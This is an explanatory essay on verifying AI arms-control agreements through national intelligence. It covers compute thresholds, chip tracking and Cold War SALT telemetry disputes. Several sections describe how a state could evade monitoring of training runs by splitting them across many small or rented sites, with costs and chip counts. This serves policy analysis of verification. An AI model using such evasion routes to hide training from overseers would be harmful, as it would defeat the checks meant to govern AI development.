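# Using Intelligence to Verify Foreign AI Programs: Intercepts, Intrusion, Procurement Tracking and Human Sources

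## What it means to verify by intelligence

Verification means finding out whether another state is keeping an agreement. States that limited warships, missiles and chemical weapons in the twentieth century had to decide how to do this, and governments now discussing limits on artificial intelligence face the same problem. They can ask the other state for access, or they can use unilateral verification, which relies on their own satellites, listening stations, hackers and agents and does not require the other state's cooperation.

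Cooperative verification depends on the monitored state to declare its sites and equipment, let inspectors in to check the declarations, or accept monitoring devices on its hardware. In the 2025 University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe cooperative verification as an exchange between a Prover, who tries to show that it complies, and a Verifier, who weighs the evidence. Unilateral verification has no Prover, because the observed state is not trying to show that it complies and may be hiding things.

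States have long used both their own intelligence and inspectors to verify arms agreements. The parties to the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up. According to Harack and colleagues, nuclear arms agreements before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 also relied on each side's own intelligence collection. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*).

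Arms control treaties call a state's own monitoring systems "national technical means". The usual examples are satellites, signal-collecting stations and seismic arrays. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) extend the term to whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and the monitoring of electricity use, because none of these needs the suspected state's permission. The wider usage is convenient but can mislead, because treaties attach legal promises to the narrower one.

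### Monitoring, judgment and response

Monitoring gathers facts. An analyst might report that a rival has put up a building with a very large power supply and no declared purpose. The compliance judgment is the political decision on whether such facts amount to a violation, and it depends on the wording of the commitment and on how sure officials want to be. Officials then choose a response, which could be to request an explanation, demand an inspection, impose sanctions, start a matching program, or do nothing.

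A government can correctly identify what a building is for and still decline to call it a violation, because the agreement's wording is vague or because it would rather preserve the agreement than press the point. It can also accuse another state on thin evidence. Readers of a non-compliance finding therefore need to know which parts came from intelligence collectors and which from politicians.

No monitoring catches everything. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the INF Treaty in 1988. The working standard is adequate verification, which means detecting any violation large enough to matter in time to respond. Wasil and colleagues likewise want warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Planners could estimate how long that would take with missiles, but with AI it depends on how quickly an unauthorised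 model turns into economic or military power, which nobody knows yet.

### Four kinds of collection

Besides satellite imagery, four kinds of intelligence collection can provide information about a foreign AI program. Signals intelligence intercepts communications and electronic emissions. Network intrusion takes files, messages and logs from the computers of a laboratory, ministry or supplier. Procurement tracking follows purchases through records of orders, shipments, customs entries and payments. Human sources are people in or near the program who share what they know, whether as recruited agents, defectors or employees who come forward.

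*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes several of these methods for finding covert research projects, and compares the task to earlier searches for secret weapons programs. Whistleblowing can be cooperative, as when a state lets foreign inspectors meet its engineers regularly, or unilateral, as when another state offers those engineers asylum.

### Making a frontier model

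A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. To build one, a developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and people who can put them together. The computing power comes from specialised chips, and analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Few firms can supply such chips. Harack and colleagues name the Dutch firm ASML as the only provider of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones, and Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer.

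The developer installs the chips in one or more data centers with enough power and cooling to run them. Engineers collect the data, mostly text and other media, and write the code to train a model on it. During the training run, which lasts weeks or months, the linked chips process the data and gradually adjust hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs.

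After months of computing on thousands of chips, training produces the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file that can fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers then fine-tune the model to shape its behavior more closely and test it for abilities and dangers. Running the model to do work is called inference. In practice these stages overlap, and models that reason at length before answering have shifted more of the computing to inference.

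All this takes many people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors whom developers had credited by name: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. The lists cover models from 2023 and 2024, and Baker and colleagues expected automation to shrink such teams, which would leave fewer people who could be recruited as sources or come forward on their own.

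Some inputs to an AI program are much easier for an outsider to observe than others. Chips, buildings and power are physical, and somebody has to buy them. An outsider can learn much less about the computation, because the same hardware can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one.

### What a state might have to verify

No treaty yet limits AI development. After a summit in Beijing, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, but an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described binding agreements "with real teeth" as probably impossible for now. Even so, in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since recommended using the dialogue with China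 to prepare verification measures.

In September, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI systems and to consider a mutual pause in developing them, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that will work.

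Intelligence services would need different facts to verify each of these. For a pause, they would need to find out whether the rival is training a large model anywhere. For a testing rule, they would need to know whether the rival tested the model it actually uses and reported the results honestly. A promise about military decisions concerns how commanders and software behave in a crisis, and Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify even after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European authors, treats turning broad goals into checkable claims as a separate task.

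The most detailed text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would

- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
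- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- confine any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities;
- restrict research that would make models more capable or cheaper to train.

By the drafters' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling would allow. The cluster limit is stricter still, at sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The research restrictions are based on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a fixed ceiling on FLOP would constrain AI ability less each year. These restrictions would also be the hardest part to monitor. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would notice a large secret effort, but concede that it might miss a few researchers using common hardware.

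Under Article X of the draft, which covers intelligence, each party would use its national technical means in keeping with international law. It would also promise not to interfere with other parties' means or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The language comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The article does not require states to spy, because the drafters reasoned that they already have every incentive to do so.

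It is less clear what the promise of non-interference would protect. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. Agents and network intrusions do not fit that description, so a state could presumably arrest a spy or remove an intruder from its network without breaking the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 33 arms control treaties and found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral agreements. However, Scher and colleagues cite similar wording in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to all states, so such promises may not be limited to bilateral agreements.

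The rest of Article X adds other sources. Whistleblowers would get asylum and protection from retaliation, and contracts that forbid them to speak would be void. A party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access once the treaty's Executive Council had called for it. But the council must agree by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection of itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power backed the violator, and suggest automatic triggers based on anomalies in computing.

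That makes the article's last paragraph more important. Under that paragraph, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on their existing intelligence services. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it received. Taken literally, this means it would have to share an American tip about a Chinese site with Beijing.

Article XI sets out how the council judges complaints and responds to violations. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which the draft covers in a separate article.

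### How much intelligence can carry

Specialists disagree about how much of this work a state could do alone. Harack and colleagues find unilateral verification "of limited use" for rules about computations. They start from the fact that any suitable chip can run any program. Analysts can estimate a data center's rough scale from satellite images, and may learn from other sources what hardware is inside, but they can't determine from either what the hardware is computing. Hackers and agents can learn much more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that any state could count on continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers, since security practices change. One side might also see far more than the other, and the side that sees less would not be reassured. A government that catches a violation may not dare to show its evidence, for fear of exposing how it got it.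 They therefore give intelligence a supporting role, mainly checking whether declarations are true and complete.

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence activities as one of six layers of verification, each of which, in their view, could establish compliance by itself if fully built. Intelligence, whistleblower programs and interviews depend on how hard it is to keep a large group silent, and they may be unusually practical at short notice because they need no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. But Baker and colleagues also call intelligence adversarial, hard for third parties to verify and of unclear effectiveness. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means "a valuable starting point", but note that a violator could disguise a data center as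 another energy-hungry facility or spread its computing over many small sites.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking about different limits. Harack and colleagues ask whether a state could be sure that all of a rival's computations followed detailed rules. They deliberately assume that developers can split a training run among many data centers with little loss, so a violator would not need one enormous site that could be detected. A coarser limit is easier to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that only about a million will ultimately remain unaccounted for. It concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult but not impossible. Public information gives little basis for estimating what intelligence agencies could add. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit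 looks harder to verify, because if those million chips were each about as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for more than 58,000 forbidden clusters of 17 chips.

Intelligence is also better at finding a violation than at showing that there is none. One intercepted message can expose a hidden project, but searchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place, however often they search. Counting chips helps somewhat, because the more of the finite supply a state can account for, the smaller a hidden project would have to be.

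Intelligence can play a supporting role only if there is a cooperative verification system to support, and that system may take years to build. Harack and colleagues themselves rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, although physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. If governments agree on a limit before a cooperative system exists, they will have to rely on their own intelligence and whatever access the other side grants.

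## Turning a limit on AI into things that can be observed

Governments want to limit AI because of what it might be able to do. Intelligence collectors cannot see an ability directly, so someone must first translate the limit into questions about chips, buildings, messages and people.

American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. They cared about warheads, but nobody could count those without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT treaties therefore counted launchers, which satellites could see. SALT II, signed in 1979, also had a rule for missiles that carry several warheads. In Bennett and Kupperman's *The Battle Over Verification* (1979), a newspaper debate, Bennett explained that once the Soviet Union had tested a missile with multiple warheads,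 every launcher of the same design counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile.

Such substitutes can fail. American officials thought SALT I would stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 into SS-11 silos they had only slightly enlarged, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). Limits on computation have a similar weakness. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends monitoring training computation for now, but calls it a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability.

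### Four rules compared

| Rule | What collectors would have to see | Where it happens | When they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Enough chips for a forbidden run, and signs that they are training one model | One large data center, or many sites working together | Before the run ends |
| Ban on undeclared data centers | A site that is missing from the declared list | Building sites, power connections, chip deliveries | Before the site starts computing |
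| Ban on certain research | What researchers are testing and discussing | Offices and small clusters of chips | Before anyone uses the result in a large run |
| Cap on capability | What a model can do | Wherever the developer tests or runs it | Before the developer deploys or copies it |

The ban on undeclared data centers is the easiest to verify from outside, because an undeclared site is itself a violation, whatever its chips are computing. Analysts do need a reliable list of declared sites to check it against. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips and several modest sites can work together as one large one.

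Verifying a cap on training also requires accounting for what known data centers do, because the same chips may be doing permitted or forbidden work. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from searching for hidden computing. Even a trusted power meter would not be enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much hidden computation is possible.

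A cap on capability is even harder to verify. Somebody has to test the model, which is impossible if its existence is secret, and even good access leaves uncertainty about what it can do. There may also be no single event to look for because, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

The Senate committee found that SALT II's provisions also varied in how hard they were to monitor. It judged that the United States could monitor most of the counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence, but that limits on the qualities of weapons were far harder to monitor and a few provisions could be monitored only with low confidence.

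### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that rate.

- Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.
- The run needs 10^27 divided by that number, which is about 29 million chip-days.
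- To finish in 100 days, the developer needs some 290,000 chips.
- At 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, they draw about 375 MW.

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a tenth of that: 29,000 chips and 38 MW for the same 100 days.

Newer chips make the site smaller. According to figures in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. The 10^27 run then takes about 13 million chip-days, or 129,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip drew 2 kW, the site would need about 260 MW. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 0.6 × 10^15 operations a second, so a developer using it would need about 480,000 chips. An analyst who doesn't know which chips are inside a building could therefore misjudge its capacity by a factor of almost four.

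The chip count depends as much on two other assumptions. These speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the count. The developer can also use fewer chips by taking longer.

Long training runs make little sense today, because a rival's run that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. Rahman puts the longest useful run at about four and a half months. But an agreement that slowed progress would remove much of the disadvantage of long runs, and under the growth rates Rahman assumes for a strict treaty, the longest useful run would be 740 days. In that time, 39,000 H100s drawing about 50 MW could complete the 10^27 FLOP run, and analysts who looked only for 375 MW sites would miss it.

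### Splitting the run across sites

Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. Distributed training reduces the need to do this. In DiLoCo methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes. Clark's *Import AI 398* describes a version from Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, and notes that much AI policy is based on the assumption that governments can control development by watching large data centers.

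Splitting the 100-day, 10^27 run on H100s across sites would change what can be observed as follows. The chip and power figures per site don't account for the efficiency lost by splitting.

| Observable | One site | 100 sites | 18,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 290,000 | 2,900 | 16 |
| Power at each site | 375 MW | 3.8 MW | 21 kW |
| Total chips to buy or rent | 290,000 | More | Far more |
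| Training traffic between sites | None | Regular | Regular |
| Places where someone might notice | 1 | 100 | 18,000 |

Satellite imagery loses the most value as evidence. A 375 MW load needs a large plant and a major grid connection, whereas a 21 kW load could pass for that of a small business. Procurement records lose much less value, because the developer still has to obtain the chips and needs more of them than before.

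Rahman modeled an evader who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines. Over two years, two such sites with $1.6 million of hardware could pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, about three times the cost of using one site. Reaching 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Those sites would hold about 75,000 chips, while a single data center would need roughly 2,000 on the same assumptions. The resulting AI model would also be worse, because small sites lack the memory to train a large one efficiently. Rahman estimates that one data center could match its quality with about a fifth of the computation.

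Splitting is therefore an easy way around a very low ceiling but a difficult way around a high one, at least with sites this small. A state willing to run a few dozen medium-sized data centers would face a smaller penalty, but it would also have larger sites for others to find.

The evidence is weaker for larger runs. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. The result for 10^24 FLOP is a small extrapolation, to about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, but the result for 10^26 FLOP extrapolates to about 200 times as much.

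Rahman expects internet monitoring to do little against such a run, because the traffic is encrypted and each site sends no more data than a household might. Chip registries, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look more promising. Detection is harder if the developer rents its chips, because there are then no chip purchases to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run among cloud providers to the way money launderers split deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. Each provider sees only a customer whose use is permitted, so somebody has to combine the providers' records to detect the run.

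### Research leaves a much smaller trace

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each one took to develop. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

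*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts that second cap at around 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the run in the worked example. Eight H100s could complete a run of that size in under four days while drawing about 10 kW. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design most language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and one H100 could repeat them in little more than a day.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. Many of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could test them without training a model. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

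Research may become easier to detect. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing in larger models, where many promising ideas fail. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to use less computing, and Barnett studied a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips.

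Collectors who want to verify a research ban would therefore have to look mainly at people and their communications. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that tens of thousands of people at most have the relevant skills. That is few enough to watch, though watching them would probably work less well once automation shrinks the teams. The paper also suggests that inspectors could review the code of large declared training runs for unpublished methods. This would catch forbidden research when a developer tried to use it on monitored chips, but not if the developer had enough hidden chips to use instead.

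### How much detection is enough

According to *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the standard of adequate verification developed during the SALT debates, when officials under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter applied it to militarily significant cheating. Defense Secretary Harold Brown argued that American monitoring put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because the United States would detect any cheating large enough to matter, and anything small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk.

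In *SALT II: Verification*, Milburn and Watman (1979) divided a weapons program into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and thought the United States could detect all of these stages except research. In their example, even if the chance of detection were only 50% at each of the other stages, a program would have about a 6% chance of escaping detection at all four. This figure assumes the chances are independent. If one deception or blind spot covered several stages, the risk of missing the program would be much higher.

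Critics objected that the standard excused small violations. In what SIPRI calls the "legalistic" view, any breach shows how far a state can be trusted, and a state that gets away with small breaches may try larger ones. A paper from about 1977, since released by the NRO (the American spy satellite agency), said signs that a state intends to break out of the limits must be as visible as the breakout itself, and called ambiguity "intolerable." The Reagan administration later replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, a stricter test that gave more weight to on-site inspection.

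SIPRI notes that pursuing every minor breach, as the stricter view requires, produces more false alarms and puts more strain on analysts and the treaty. Some critics went further and wanted proof that no cheating was taking place. They liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no evidence could meet their demand.

For AI, Brown's double bind works best against large hidden data centers. It is much weaker for research, where a violation on eight chips can matter a great deal once someone applies the result on 100,000 chips. Those who worry about small violations have a stronger case with AI research than they had with missiles.

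Evidence can inform the choice of a standard but cannot settle it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from seismology. Officials who set a computing threshold would likewise have to decide how large a hidden run their intelligence services must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

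### In time to respond

Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapons program took at least ten years from research to deployment, so American analysts could miss the early signs and still have years to react. The Senate committee expected to receive intelligence alongside a monitoring report every six months, but a 100-day AI training run could start and finish between two reports.

The frontier also moves quickly. Rahman cites yearly growth of 1.37-fold in chip performance per dollar, threefold in the efficiency of training methods and 3.5-fold in spending on frontier models. Together these double the effective computing behind a leading model about every three months. Effective computing is not the same as capability, but a violator who gained half a year could be two doublings ahead of a rival who had stood still. Rahman assumes slower growth under a strict treaty, with a doubling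 about every 17 months. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore give its members more time to catch a violation.

The deadline also comes before the violator has gained anything. A missile force takes years to build after the first successful test, whereas a developer can copy a finished model at once. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after that point.

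If a government needs 60 days to confirm a finding, choose a response and carry it out, its intelligence agencies have to detect a 100-day training run by day 40 to respond before it ends. Chip orders and construction can give earlier warning of a new site. But a state that diverts a declared data center doesn't need to order chips or build anything, so the training run itself may be the only warning.

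## Intercepted signals: from missile telemetry to AI programs

American analysts learned much of what they knew about new Soviet missiles by intercepting radio signals from their test flights. A missile under test radios measurements to its engineers, and anyone with a good enough antenna in the right place can record them. These measurements, called telemetry, were important evidence of compliance with the parts of SALT II that limited missiles' characteristics. Their encryption led to a dispute that lasted more than a decade.

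### Reading a test flight

A test missile usually sent its data on 40 to 60 channels, which covered its path, speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead releases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). Soviet engineers had a key to the channels and a list for converting each trace into units of pressure, temperature or flow, but American analysts had to work without either. In *Telemetry Analysis*, the CIA's David Brandwein described how they managed.

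Their first job was to work out which channel was which. Every flight needs certain measurements, such as acceleration and the pressure in the thrust chamber, so analysts knew what to look for and could test a guess against physics. A rocket stage with constant thrust gets lighter as it burns propellant, so its acceleration *a* rises along a known curve:

*a* (K₁ − *t*) = K₂

Here *t* is the time since the stage ignited. K₁ is the missile's weight at ignition divided by the rate at which it burns propellant, and K₂ is the thrust divided by the same rate. A trace that followed this curve probably recorded acceleration. If a second trace had the same small bumps without the curve, it probably recorded chamber pressure. Engine shutdown helped identify the other traces, because pressure in the fuel lines fell to zero in under a second while the pump's turbine took four to eight seconds to stop.

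Acceleration was the most useful measurement. In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignites 105 seconds into the flight and shuts down at 250 seconds. If the analyst extends the acceleration curve past shutdown, it becomes infinite at 308 seconds, when the missile would have burned away its whole weight. The stage burned propellant for 145 seconds, and the remaining weight would have taken another 58 seconds to burn at the same rate. The empty stage and its payload together therefore weighed 40% as much as the propellant (58 ÷ 145), which sets an upper limit on the payload's weight.

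To turn that ratio into kilograms, analysts needed at least one real size or weight. They could find a tank's diameter from how fast its liquid sloshed. The pipe from the upper tank vibrated rather like an organ pipe, and its pitch gave the length of the lower tank. How fast the two tanks emptied helped identify the propellants. From these measurements analysts could calculate the burn rate, then multiply it by K₁ to get the missile's weight and by K₂ to get its thrust. Each step depended on the ones before it, and Brandwein warned that one wrong conclusion would cause errors in the rest.

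Treaty negotiators cared most about throw-weight. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defined it as the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles (which carry the warheads), the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. Analysts could estimate it by subtracting the empty stage's weight from the missile's weight at burnout.

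Counting warheads was simpler. A missile with several warheads maneuvers before it releases each one, and the treaty counted these maneuvers even if the missile released nothing. A test of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could include no more than ten such maneuvers. American analysts could follow them by radar as well as through telemetry.

### The listening posts and the loss of Iran

Telemetry signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground station normally can't receive them until the missile rises above its horizon. By then the first stage has often burned out. The United States therefore placed receivers around the Soviet Union. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes stations in Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, Japan and the Aleutian Islands, as well as ships and aircraft. Intercepted communications often gave enough warning of a launch for the aircraft to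 take off. Still, telemetry was never enough by itself. Bernard (2016) writes in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* that analysts could determine a weapon's true performance only by combining several kinds of data.

The CIA's sites in northern Iran, codenamed TACKSMAN, were the best placed. One was much closer than any other American station to Tyuratam, the main Soviet test site for intercontinental missiles. The Iranian revolution closed the sites in early 1979, a few months before Presidents Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II.

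Opponents of the treaty said the loss of the Iranian stations made it unverifiable. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reports that Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the administration's claims about verification a "fraud". The stations had operated around the clock and alerted other collectors when to look. Graham said mountains would block the view from Turkey, and that U-2 spy planes could not stay up all day or carry the tons of equipment used in Iran.

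In their newspaper debate, Bennett agreed with Kupperman that the Iranian sites had provided the best view of the low, early part of each flight. But he argued that satellites could still photograph and measure test missiles, and that a radar in the Aleutians could track the descending warheads closely enough to calculate throw-weight. Kupperman replied that the United States had lost almost all its ability to measure throw-weight and the power and efficiency of the boosters. Bennett's case was good on throw-weight but weaker on launch-weight, which the treaty also limited, because a radar at the far end of the flight can track only what arrives there. Milburn and Watman's *SALT II* argues more generally that verifying a treaty takes less precision than preparing for war.

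Replacing the sites was also a diplomatic problem. The United States had planned to fly U-2s from Pakistan, but the plan was in doubt after it cut off aid over Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. According to Kupperman, Turkey wanted Soviet permission before letting the planes use its airspace. American collectors had already left a Pakistani site by 1970 and suspended work in Turkey for three years from 1975. Unilateral verification can depend heavily on other countries.

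### How SALT II came to allow some encryption

The SALT I agreement of 1972 banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" but did not mention telemetry, and even Americans were unsure whether encrypting it counted as concealment. That July, Brandwein learned that the US Air Force planned to encrypt the telemetry from all its missile tests by 1974. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein (1972) worried that this might violate identical wording in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and urged superiors at the CIA to get the plan changed.

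The Soviet Union began encoding some channels of its missile telemetry in the mid-1970s. For several years Washington would not let its negotiators say the word "telemetry", for fear of revealing what American stations could intercept, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). They had to argue about "concealment measures" until a Soviet negotiator used the word.

On July 29, 1978, the Soviet Union heavily encrypted the telemetry from an SS-18 test. The Federation of American Scientists reported that this was the first time the Soviets had encoded data that would help the United States work out the missile's throw-weight and the characteristics of its reentry vehicle. The Soviets did so again on December 21, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was meeting Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko to finish the treaty.

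The next day the two men discussed a rule against withholding telemetry when doing so would impede verification. Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko accepted the principle but had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. On December 23 Vance told Gromyko that the July 29 encryption would break the rule even as the Soviets worded it. Vance (1978) wrote in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" this.

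That was a weak basis for an understanding, and the Carter administration tried to strengthen it. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979) reports that in January the administration told Moscow the December test was an example of what the new rule would ban. Some officials thought CIA Director Stansfield Turner was exaggerating the importance of telemetry and endangering the treaty. The Soviet ambassador later accepted an American note saying that both tests had impeded verification, but the Soviet government never said so itself.

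SALT II, signed in June 1979, allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded "verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". A staff report accompanying the treaty acknowledged that the parties had no agreed criteria for judging when encryption would impede verification.

Both governments had reasons to leave the wording vague. According to *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985), both wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have forced the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities. The CIA had pushed for a complete ban on encryption. Soviet officials suspected that the United States was using verification as a cover for collecting military secrets.

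General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, called the clause a "Catch 22" in *Engineer Memoirs*. Moscow had promised not to encrypt data covered by the treaty, then refused to include in the treaty what the Americans wanted to know. Paul Warnke, who had led the American delegation, was less worried. He expected the United States to notice quickly if the Soviet Union hid something important, and to raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for questions about compliance.

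Another SS-18 test, in April 1979, had already shown how hard that might be. Administration officials said the encryption didn't matter because the SS-18 was an old missile and the rule concerned new or modified ones. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979) reports that a Senate aide asked how anyone could be sure it was an old missile if the data that would show this was encoded. The officials answered that, with eavesdropping devices and spy satellites, Americans could recognize a test of a familiar missile even if some of its telemetry was encoded. Their answer is reasonable for a missile analysts have watched many times, but less so for one that has been slightly modified.

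### The SS-25 and the list of channels

The Soviet Union encrypted much more of its telemetry from about 1981. Ralph Earle, Warnke's successor, thought it did so because Washington had made clear that it would not ratify SALT II and would only avoid undercutting it. Published estimates of the encrypted share ranged from 30% to 98%.

The dispute reached its peak over the SS-25 missile. SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of intercontinental missile, and Moscow had chosen the SS-24. In early 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, which it said was a modernized version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The treaty allowed such changes if length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight stayed within 5% of the original. The United States estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's.

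Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the older SS-13 and overestimated the new SS-25. For the Soviet claim to be true, the American ratio would have had to be more than 40% too high. That would be a large error, but Miller cites a report that American analysts knew less about the SS-13 than about newer missiles, because it was old and the Soviet Union had deployed only a few. Unencrypted telemetry from the SS-25 would have settled the dispute over that missile but not over the SS-13.

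The Soviet Union also encoded this missile's telemetry more than any other's. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) put the encoded share at more than 90% and said the purpose was to stop the United States from verifying that the missile was new. Moscow insisted that its encryption complied with the treaty and offered to discuss it if the United States would say which channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew which ones.

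The United States had agreed to an encryption rule that it could not enforce without revealing its intelligence capabilities. Under the treaty, encryption was a violation only if it impeded verification, which depended on what else American stations could collect. Only the United States knew that. To prove a violation, it would have had to list the channels it relied on, which would have shown Moscow what its analysts could receive and interpret. Moscow might also have inferred that the United States had another way to measure anything missing from the list. But if the United States kept the list secret, Moscow could keep denying that it had impeded verification.

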